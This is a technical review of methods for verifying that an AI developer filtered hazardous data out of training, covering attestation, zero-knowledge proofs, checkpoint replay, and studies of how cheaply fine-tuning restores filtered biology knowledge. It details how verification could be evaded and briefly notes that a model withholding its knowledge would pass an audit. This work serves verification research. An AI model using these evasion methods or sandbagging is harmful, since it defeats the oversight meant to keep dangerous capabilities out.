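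Pretraining a commercial model on one server would take too long. The K2 model of the same size trained on more than 40 times as much text in pretraining alone, which would take the same server about four years. Developers therefore spread pretraining over many machines, and a run on 4,096 GPUs would occupy 512 servers of this kind. Each server's report covers only the software on that server. The verifier also needs evidence that all 512 ran approved code and that each accepted data only from the others, since a single unmeasured machine could send updates computed from unfiltered text.

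The traffic between servers also needs encryption. Asad and Grunseid explain that this is harder than encrypting the connections inside one server, but they did not measure it. The overhead grows with the share of time that GPUs spend exchanging data, so it could well exceed 13% for a large run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that TEEs add a lot of overhead to work that moves a lot of data in and out.

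Long runs also stop and restart. When a server fails, its replacement has to prove which software it runs before it joins. The program then reloads a checkpoint from storage outside the protected area and has to check that the checkpoint's hash matches the one it computed when saving. Otherwise, a developer could cause a failure, put a checkpoint from an unfiltered run into storage, and let the attested run continue from it. The final report would then be genuine but list the wrong data. The verifier also has to assume that nobody has bypassed the chips' protections with a physical attack.

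### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a calculation has a stated result without revealing its private inputs. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer or the chip, only the mathematics and the software that implements it. (Some versions also need public parameters from a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secrets from that setup could forge proofs.)

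*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies this to fine-tuning. Before training, the developer publishes the hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset, and the hash of a manifest of the training settings and data rules. The dataset commitment is the root of a Merkle tree in which each leaf is a hash of one example together with its expected answer and labels for its source, license and preprocessing.

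Each training step uses a small batch of examples. In public mode, a published random seed determines the batches, and the verifier can work out which examples each step used. In private mode, the proof shows that every example belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which one it is, and this takes about 6% longer. The developer can also set limits on categories of data:

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the examples used in step t, M assigns each example to categories, and γ contains the limit for each category. The sum runs over one pass through the data. Akgül and colleagues used such limits to cap the amount of medical text, for instance. A filter policy could likewise set a limit of zero for documents that failed the filter.

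The proof for a step then shows that the program computed the update correctly from that batch, with the settings in the manifest. A chain of hashes joins the steps:

hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

Δₜ is the change to the weights, ηₜ is the learning rate (which controls the size of the change), and metaₜ identifies the step and its batch. Each proof begins at the value where the previous one ended, which prevents an extra update on undeclared text. The developer then combines all the steps' proofs into one. Nobody can compute the chained value from the released file alone, because it depends on the whole history. The final proof must therefore also establish an ordinary hash of the final weights, which the verifier can compare with the released file's hash.

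This method protects against undeclared data better than the others here, but it depends on correct labels. The proof shows only that the run used no example labeled as hazardous, so a developer who labels a virology manual as harmless still gets a valid proof. Showing that the labels are right requires separate evidence that the filter ran. The proof also covers only the hash of the starting weights.

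Akgül and colleagues prove updates only to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, with ranks from 4 to 16. They don't claim their method is ready for training that changes all the weights. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the program rounds the weights to a fixed number of digits and approximates some functions. These changes raised perplexity by 2 to 3%. The developer would have to release the rounded weights, or show separately that the released weights differ from the rounded ones only by rounding.

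On a server with up to four GPUs, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, for texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Doubling the length to 4,096 tokens raised the rank-8 time to 40 seconds. Checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds on a laptop. One pass over the larger dataset, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8, which would be feasible for many developers.

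These times are hard to interpret, though, because the paper neither names the base model nor gives its number of parameters. They also look very fast beside those in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reports 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of running models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 512 tokens, without any training. A training step includes running the model, and Akgül and colleagues used batches of 64 longer texts. Different methods and hardware may explain some of the gap, but the base model may also have been very small, or the proof may cover less of the calculation than the description suggests. The result is therefore weak evidence that anyone could prove the fine-tuning of a model like Larch today.

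Proofs of full training are much further from practical use. Liang and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for language models. The largest example they cite is Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with roughly 10 million parameters. If Larch's pretraining processed 4 million tokens per step, it would have 125,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps one after another would take more than three and a half years even for VGG-11, which is several hundred times smaller than Larch.

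In a method from Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves how the committed weights score on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor could use this method to ask questions about dangerous biology without seeing the weights, and the developer couldn't swap in another model for the test. But the proof contains no evidence about the training data, and a model that had learned to withhold its knowledge would pass.

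| | Signed record | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier must trust | The signer, or an independent operator who runs the training | The chip's maker, the reviewers of the code and, for AICert, the cloud provider | The designers of the proof system and its software |
| Cost | Under 0.4 seconds per run in AIBoMGen | 10–13% on eight GPUs; hashing and signing add at most 0.32% in small runs | 17–31 seconds per step for adapters; about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11 |
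| Largest demonstrated scale | Small TensorFlow models in AIBoMGen, though size is no real obstacle | 14.7 million parameters with a signed training report; about 43 billion in speed tests without one | Roughly 10 million parameters for full training; adapters for a language model of unstated size |
| Undeclared data | Can't rule it out if the signer is dishonest | Rules it out within the run if the code can read only inputs that it hashes | Rules it out for the proved updates, but not in the starting weights or behind false labels |

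## Checkpoint substitution and its detection by replay

No one has yet shown that trusted hardware can sign for a whole training run across the thousands of GPUs a large model can require, and mathematical proofs of full training are still far too slow. A verifier can instead check a run on ordinary hardware by repeating small parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints during training and commits to them. The verifier picks two neighboring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the later one.

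### Ways to pass off the wrong weights

Suppose Larch's developer also has a model trained on unfiltered text and wants the verifier to accept it as the filtered one. The developer could use any of these methods:

- A second, secret run: the developer records the filtered run honestly but releases weights from another run. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, describe a variant in which the developer secretly trains the verified model further on its own data and deploys the result.
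- A false start: the developer begins with weights that already contain what a model learned from unfiltered text, and declares them to be fresh random numbers.
- A joined run: the record starts with early checkpoints from the filtered run and continues with late checkpoints from the unfiltered one.
- Invented checkpoints: the developer hides the jump between two real checkpoints by calculating weights that lie between them, which no training produced.
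- Undeclared data: the run is real, but the developer slips extra text into some batches or adds whole batches that the record leaves out.

Replay can't detect a second, secret run, because the record of the filtered run is true and passes every check. To detect the substitution, the verifier has to compare the hash of the released weights with the hash of the last recorded checkpoint, allowing for any documented conversion. With this check, a developer who wants to release the unfiltered model needs a false record that ends in that model's weights. The remaining methods produce such a record.

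### From proof of learning to proof of training data

Proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a way to settle who trained a model. The owner keeps a log of checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. A thief who has only the final weights would have to forge the log, which was supposed to take at least as much computation as training the model. Chan and colleagues proposed using the same method to show that a developer had trained only on a public body's data collection.

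*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented forgeries that took a fraction of the computation of earlier ones and worked under many settings of the check. It concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how training works.

A filtering claim also faces a more determined opponent. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training, but a developer with something to hide may be willing to pay for one. A proof of training data, as Choi and colleagues define it, therefore has to withstand any attack that is computationally feasible. The developer hands over a transcript, which contains the data in order, the training settings and code, and the checkpoints. Two conditions must hold:

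- Uniqueness: the developer can't find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights.
- Faithfulness: the verifier can detect checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced.

Choi and colleagues offer a set of practical tests for these conditions, with no guarantee that the tests stop every attack. The most direct is to retrain a segment and measure the reproduction error:

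error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The error is the distance between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. A segment passes if the error stays below a limit ε with probability greater than 1 − δ over the randomness of the hardware.

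### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

If the developer falsely declares the unfiltered model's weights to be a random initialization and trains honestly from there, every segment replays correctly, so retraining segments doesn't expose the deception. Statistical tests can check whether the starting weights look random, but they are loose enough for an attacker to pass with carefully chosen weights.

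Choi and colleagues take the choice away from the developer by deriving a random seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, H is a hash function and ∘ means concatenation. The developer picks s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random number generator turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data. A verifier who has the hashes of the data can recompute both.

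A developer who wants particular starting weights now has to find a seed that generates them, and because of the hash function, they can only do this by trial and error. Each dataset allows about 4.3 billion values of s_rand, and the developer can make many more attempts by slightly changing the data. But a model with billions of weights has so many possible starting points that no feasible search would find one close to the developer's choice.

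The seed also blocks attacks in which a developer who knows the current weights designs examples that can push them in a chosen direction. Because the order is fixed, the developer has to choose all the data before it knows what the weights will be when each example is used, and changing one bit of one document reshuffles the whole dataset.

In principle, the developer could still search for a random initialization from which honest training reaches the desired final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for large networks. Rearranging a network's internal units gives an enormous number of equivalent networks with different weights, and training is equally likely to end at any of them. The argument assumes that these equivalent networks lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues haven't proved. It fails for simple linear models, where every initialization leads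 to nearly the same result.

This method requires the whole dataset to exist before training begins, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning. A new seed can fix the data order for a stage such as mid-training. But that stage doesn't begin with random weights, so the verifier also has to check that its starting weights have the same hash as the last checkpoint of the previous stage.

### What the tests on GPT-2 found

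Choi and colleagues tested their checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. Retraining one segment takes about 5.6% of the compute used in the original run, so they looked for tests that need less compute to decide which segments to retrain.

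Memorization is one sign a verifier can check for. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. Choi and colleagues subtract the loss on a training document from the average loss on text held out of training, so a high score means the model predicts the document unusually well. On average, the documents in a training segment score highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and the effect then fades. A verifier can look for this pattern using 1% of the documents in each segment. The new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, excluding any retraining.

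Choi and colleagues made a joined run by switching to a second GPT-2 run after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between neighboring checkpoints jumped at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier segments. They also made fake checkpoints by blending two real ones in proportions that kept the loss on held-out text looking normal. These failed the memorization test because training on the declared data had not produced them. A legitimate run can also contain jumps, as when the K2 Team returned to earlier checkpoints, so the record must show where each restart began.

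The memorization test missed undeclared data when Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more text from GitHub to one segment. The model had still learned the declared documents, so those scored as usual, and the verifier couldn't test documents it didn't know about. For a filtering claim, a verifier allowed to see the documents that the filter removed could test those, but it would still miss hazardous text from another source.

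Retraining the segment did expose the additions. Every document in a segment affects the weights at the end of that segment, so a verifier who trains only on the declared documents gets different weights. The 5% addition, about 25 million tokens, produced a difference distinguishable from hardware noise.

The verifier still has to find the right segment to retrain. If the developer adds data throughout the run, a few randomly chosen segments will probably include some of it. If it adds a lot of data to one segment, the weights move unusually far there, which gives the verifier a reason to retrain that segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments escapes detection, because it doesn't move the weights conspicuously and random checks are likely to miss it.

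A developer can also hide a larger jump by leaving out some declared data to make room for the undeclared data. Another memorization test estimates how much declared data is missing, and it detected an omission of 5%. The developer might instead temporarily use a lower learning rate than it declared, which makes each update smaller. Choi and colleagues leave open whether this would work without harming the model.

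### Telling rounding from cheating

Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPU software often tests several methods and uses whichever runs fastest at that moment, so the order can differ between runs. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some error, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within that tolerance.

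*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how large honest errors are by repeating single training steps and recording the largest distance between the resulting weights. For a small image classifier, the distance was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of GPU and 10⁻⁷ between an RTX 4090 and a V100. Fixing the order of operations reduced the error to zero on the same hardware, but the error between the two GPU types was 10⁻⁶. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training large models, the error reached 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. A verifier that set the tolerance by testing only on its own type of GPU could therefore reject an honest developer who had used a different type.

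Suliman and colleagues also tested data forging, in which a developer replaces a batch in the record with a different one that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. When the attack replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit numbers, and at least 100 times with bfloat16. When it replaced only one example in 100 with bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than honest error. The data-derived seed would help detect this, because replacing even one document changes the order of all the others. The networks in these tests had at most 5.7 million parameters, so the margins may differ for large language models.

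One way to avoid the problem is to make the replay exact. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer log how it rounded borderline numbers, so that the verifier can round them the same way. These logs are large. *OVIG*, which proposes a method that tolerates rounding differences, reports that exact replay needs about 1,149 times as much storage as its own method.

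*OVIG* divides training into intervals and compares gradients rather than weights. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on a batch. The check has four steps:

1. Before the real training, someone trustworthy runs a short part of it on several types of GPU, records how much the gradients differ, and triples those differences to set a limit.
2. The developer trains the model and commits to the weights at the end of each interval.
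3. The verifier replays a randomly chosen interval, then calculates the gradient on one batch twice, with its own final weights and with the developer's.
4. The verifier compares the two gradients number by number and checks the whole spread of differences against the limit, from the smallest to the largest.

The test uses the whole spread of weight differences because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. In tests with ten types of GPU, at most 0.43% of honest steps failed, even before the limit was tripled. When the limit was set using a different dataset, up to 1.1% of honest intervals failed.

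The check detected every instance of four kinds of cheating: dropping part of a batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. For Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, changing one token next to the target was enough to fail the check.

In a harder test, the attacker knew the rules and pushed the model toward chosen wrong answers as strongly as each check allowed. The attack changed 86% of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B, both with no check and with a memorization test based on the work of Choi and colleagues. A check on the distance between weights, as in proof of learning, stopped the attack when the verifier replayed one step at a time, but the attack changed 31% of the answers when the verifier replayed 400 steps at a time and 100% at 2,000. With the gradient test, the attack changed none of the answers at any length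 up to 2,000 steps.

These results cover only fine-tuning of selected parts of existing models, and only the intervals that the verifier replays. The attacker aimed to change particular answers rather than to teach the model a hazardous subject. Training on new hazardous text would probably change the gradients more than a carefully limited manipulation does, but *OVIG* didn't test this.

Longer intervals need much less storage. For a job of a million steps that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, saving the weights every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. With a committee of five checking 5% of the intervals, the whole process added 14.3% to the computing time.

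### Replaying one block of a large model

A verifier who retrains segments usually needs suitable GPUs and the developer's weights, data and code, which many developers would refuse to hand over. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that replays parts of a fine-tuning job inside a TEE at the developer's own site. The weights never leave the site, and the verifier learns only whether the check passed.

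A large model doesn't fit into the protected memory of most TEEs, which was 16 gigabytes in these tests. AFTUNE therefore divides training into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighboring layers for a few consecutive steps. A block's results depend only on its weights and optimizer state at its first step (the optimizer is the program that adjusts the weights), the outputs of the layers before it, and the gradients from the layers after it.

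Training runs on ordinary GPUs. The system saves the values at the edges of each block, hashes them and sends the hashes to the verifier. After training ends, the verifier picks some blocks to check. For each one, the trusted execution environment (TEE) loads the saved values, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation, and compares the results within a small tolerance.

Neighboring blocks share the hashes at their common edge, so the developer can't report one output for a block and a different input for the next. If every block is correct and the verifier has the right hashes for the starting weights and the data, the whole job is correct. In AFTUNE's intended use, a client supplies the data to a cloud company and can hash it independently. When a developer claims to have filtered the training data, the developer is the one supplying it, so the verifier needs hashes from an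 attested run of the filter. Every block would still pass if the starting weights came from a model trained on unfiltered data.

Jin and colleagues measured these costs for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model:

| Size of a block | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
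| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

Even with the largest blocks, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes at this rate. The measurements used a simple optimizer. With AdamW, which many language model developers use, the overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 21% to 33% and the storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes. AFTUNE can save full checkpoints less often and recalculate the missing ones, but it must reproduce them bit for bit, which requires the same hardware and software settings as the original training. The overhead and storage requirements look manageable for fine-tuning on a modest dataset but very high for pretraining.

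AFTUNE can check a model's answers in the same way. The company saves intermediate values while the model processes a request, and a TEE later repeats some of the layers with the committed weights. This slowed Qwen3-14B by 7 to 15% and took up to about 3 megabytes per request, and each check took 18 to 27 seconds. With bfloat16, numerical errors in honest runs were so large that an attacker could change the result and stay within the tolerance. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check answers.

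### How much a sample can find

Suppose the record has N blocks, the developer tampered with k of them, and the verifier checks n at random. The chance that the verifier picks at least one false block is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n blocks out of N. For a record with 1,000 blocks, the formula gives:

| Blocks checked | 100 false blocks | 10 false blocks | 1 false block |
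|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 500 | Practically 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

These figures assume that a replay always detects a false block and that the developer can't predict which blocks the verifier will choose. The developer must therefore commit to the blocks before the verifier draws the sample. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to its checkpoints in a public ledger, and a random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next entry, determines the sample.

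Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether statistics about a run could replace the replay. None of the statistical methods they tried could distinguish an honest run from a fabricated one that copied its statistics from a real run. Replaying segments caught fabricated runs about as often as the sampling formula predicts. The networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, but the formula doesn't depend on network size.

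The developer decides how many blocks are false, which seriously weakens replay as a check on a filtering claim. Replaying almost any block would expose a developer who skipped the filter entirely, but a short burst of hazardous text is much harder to find. Suppose Larch's pretraining consists of 125,000 steps of 4 million tokens, divided into 1,000 blocks of 125 steps (500 million tokens) each. Three hundred laboratory manuals of 100,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, or about eight steps. They would fit into one block, and a verifier who checked 10 blocks would have a 99% chance of missing them. To find them with 95% probability, the verifier would have to replay 950 of the 1,000 blocks.

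Smaller blocks help a little. With a separate entry for every step, the eight hazardous steps would make eight false entries. Replaying 1% of all entries would then find at least one with a probability of about 8%, for roughly the same amount of retraining. Liu and Sharma's system makes such detailed records practical. After each update, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors and saves a hash of the much smaller result instead of all the weights. An undeclared change to only a few weights would alter this hash, so a cheat would have to change many weights, which is easier to detect when the system replays a random selection of updates. Training a 2-billion-parameter model with this system took at most 19% longer. But the chance of catching a cheat still depends on the number of false updates.

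In AFTUNE, the verifier could also check only the blocks that contain the model's first layers (the input blocks), because undeclared text enters there and the later layers correctly process whatever they receive. If the 1,000 blocks formed a grid of 10 groups of layers and 100 groups of steps, 10 checks would have a 10% chance of finding one false input block, instead of 1%. Jin and colleagues estimate that checking 10% of the input blocks would catch a known attack with 1,401 poisoned examples, spread over at least 22 groups of steps, about 90% of the time. The verifier has to keep this choice secret, since a developer who knew it could try to place the false calculation in later layers.

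It also makes sense to replay every block in which the weights moved unusually far, along with the last blocks of the run. Models partly forget what they learned early, so a developer adding hazardous text has reason to put it near the end. Neither precaution would catch a small addition in the middle of the run.

Penalties could make up for a low chance of detection, but they would have to be very large. At a 1% chance of detection, a developer breaks even only if the penalty is 99 times the gain from cheating. *OVIG* has developers put down a deposit, which they lose if they fail a check, and its formula also allows for honest developers who fail by accident. If 0.5% of honest developers fail, the deposit has to be about 198 times the gain, minus the payment for the job. A cloud company that wants to save a few hundred dollars on a fine-tuning job could afford that, but a developer with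 a model worth billions could not.

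## Mid-training and fine-tuning after the attested run

Replay is likely to miss a small amount of undeclared text. Whether that matters depends on how much later training it takes to undo a filter, since the verifier must be able to detect any undeclared stage at least that large. Several groups have measured this amount, mostly out of concern that someone will download an open model and teach it what the filter removed.

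Whether later training affects a developer's filtering claim depends on who does it. If users retrain a model after its release, the claim remains true, because the released file still has the same hash and the retrained copy is a new set of weights with its own lineage. A company that builds a product on that copy becomes the developer the verifier has to question. The original developer's claim covers all the training stages it ran before release, whether or not anyone recorded them.

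An attestation of the pretraining filter would not cover later training, which can be extensive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that removed sexual content and unneeded personal data from its pretraining text and plans to add filters for specific harms. The developer then trained a second model from the pretrained checkpoint, with separate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on safety principles. Finally, it used distillation to combine this model's abilities with those of another model that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning.

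### Filtering at both stages

O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the pretraining and the mid-training data of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their strict filter removes every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The lenient filter sends those documents to a classifier, which clears some of them. They evaluated all four combinations of filters across the two stages on two versions of a hazardous biology test. One version gives the model four answers to choose from, and the other has it rate each answer separately as a continuation of the question. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

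| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biology, choosing an answer | Biology, rating each answer | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

None of these models combined filtered pretraining with wholly unfiltered mid-training, which is the case a verifier has to worry about when an attestation covers only pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues also published a model trained with a much lighter filter, which removed only 2% of the mid-training documents, but they used that filter in pretraining too.

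The results in the table can't replace the missing experiment. After strict pretraining, switching to the lenient mid-training filter lowered one biology score by 1.4 points and raised the other by 2.3, so even the direction of the effect is unclear.

Unfiltered mid-training may well do more damage. The mid-training mixture contained 11.45 billion tokens of academic papers. O'Brien and colleagues had included a lot of science, partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on the biology test. The lenient filter removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents. If those documents were of average length, they came to about 2.5 billion tokens, or eight times as much as the longest deliberate retraining in the same study. The removed text would be more diluted than the retraining text, though, and less closely matched to the test.

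Anyone with a modest budget could test this, because the checkpoints from the end of filtered pretraining are public. Unfiltered mid-training on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,400 GPU-hours at the speed of the original training.

### Deliberate retraining on the filtered subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands an attack by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. Two passes over the papers came to about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. They updated all the weights in two of the four runs and trained LoRA adapters in the other two.

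The filtered models resisted this retraining throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Combining filtering with such a safeguard protected better against some attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning when the questions came with a passage containing the answer.

The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion that the models were trained on. The filter's effects lasted through that much retraining in these runs, but the study doesn't present it as the amount needed to restore the knowledge. Less might be enough, since O'Brien and colleagues warn that other attacks could work better. Their models were also fairly weak for their size and had no conversational fine-tuning.

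### Recovery budgets in later studies

Later studies kept fine-tuning the filtered model until it "recovered", meaning that it matched an unfiltered model on a chosen measure. The measure differs between studies.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Their weaker filter removed biology articles, and their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until the loss on unseen biology articles fell to the level of the model trained without filtering. This took 92 million tokens of biology after strict filtering and 85 million after weak filtering. It took only 13 million for a model that had learned biology and then undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training.

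The original collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing the strict filter took about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen.

Shilov and colleagues were mainly testing an alternative to filtering called knowledge localization. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), keeps the biology articles in the training data but lets them change only a small reserved part of the network. When training ends, the developer sets the weights in that part to zero. The resulting model also needed 92 million tokens to recover, and the method handles mislabeled articles better than filtering does.

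SGTM would require a different claim from the developer, because the run trains on the hazardous text. The run also produces two usable models, one with the hazardous knowledge and one with it deleted. The training record would have to include the deletion and the hash of the resulting weights. Otherwise, the developer could deploy the weights from just before the deletion.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective method replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth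 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

They then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until the loss on medical text matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had gone through unlearning, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

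*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses a similar measure, the loss on unseen PubMed text, and reports absolute token counts. Its largest model had 1.03 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens. The document-filtered version matched the unfiltered model after further training on 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text, and the token-filtered version needed 0.23 million.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, filters the documents but also uses some of the removed ones in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step on them that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the recovery budget to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the budget for filtering alone but still 0.010% of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small.

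DETER also complicates attestation because the removed documents are an input to the run, so the developer can't claim that the training program read only text that passed the filter. Reversing one sign in the code would turn the suppression steps into ordinary training on the most heavily medical documents in the collection, so a verifier would have to check the code as well as the list of inputs.

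The largest token budget comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of protein models rather than language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with viral proteins filtered out, then fine-tuned them on the removed proteins. Within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, models of every size predicted hidden parts of viral proteins as well as their unfiltered counterparts did. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost less than $80.

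| Study | Largest model | Measure of recovery | Later training needed | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Questions on hazardous biology | Resisted 305 million tokens | 0.06% (of pretraining and mid-training) |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 92 million tokens of biology after strict filtering, plus as much other text | 2.5%, counting only biology |
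| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Loss on medical text | 1.5 times (documents) or 13 times (tokens) the budget after unlearning | Reported only as ratios |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed text | 0.10 million after document filtering, 2.09 million after DETER | 0.0005% and 0.010% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (proteins) | Loss on viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% |

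The shares for filtering alone differ by a factor of about 5,000, so neither their average nor any single one is a sound budget for a commercial model. Much of the difference probably comes from the use of different measures. The papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is roughly 16 papers. A model can pick up the style and common vocabulary of medical writing from 16 papers, which lowers its loss, but it can hardly learn medicine from them.

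Some results in Glarou and Jaggi are consistent with this. The DETER model reached the target loss on PubMed text after 0.010% of its pretraining budget. On medical exam questions, it still scored below the merely filtered model when the longest attack ended, at 0.08% of that budget. Budgets based on loss may therefore greatly understate how much training it takes to restore usable knowledge.

The effect of model size also differed between the studies. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share. The larger language models were also pretrained on more text than the smaller ones, while the protein models all had the same amount of pretraining data. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters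 would behave.

### Later training on harmless text

Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with biological weapons, and verification would be easier if verifiers could ignore it. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack with ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't improve. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard they had added to other models after pretraining by disrupting the models' internal processing of dangerous subjects.

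They also fine-tuned a filtered model on 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, after removing questions that contained terms from their list. Its score on hazardous biology rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The unfiltered model's score rose by about the same amount, from 43.6% to 45.6%, which suggests that both models had simply become better at multiple-choice tests.

Text closer to the filtered subject has less predictable effects. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to mid-training. They hoped this would make the models harder to retrain, but it often raised the scores instead. They suspect the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

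Fine-tuning on permitted data can also restore part of a real ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. It got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still did better, so the filter kept part of its effect.

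Fine-tuning an image generator on safe data can make its output less safe. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on about 8 million synthetic images after removing every image that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. When given prompts that mostly asked for unsafe content, the model still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it on a small collection of entirely safe, real images raised this share by 8.7 percentage points, about as much as if 5% of the original training images had been unsafe. The switch from synthetic to real images may explain part of the increase, because a model trained on filtered real images from the start produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time.

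O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against knowledge that depends on precise facts from a few documents, but works poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. This could explain why the biology results look so different. An image generator can produce a violent scene by combining things it learned from harmless pictures, but a language model can't easily work out a laboratory procedure from ordinary text.

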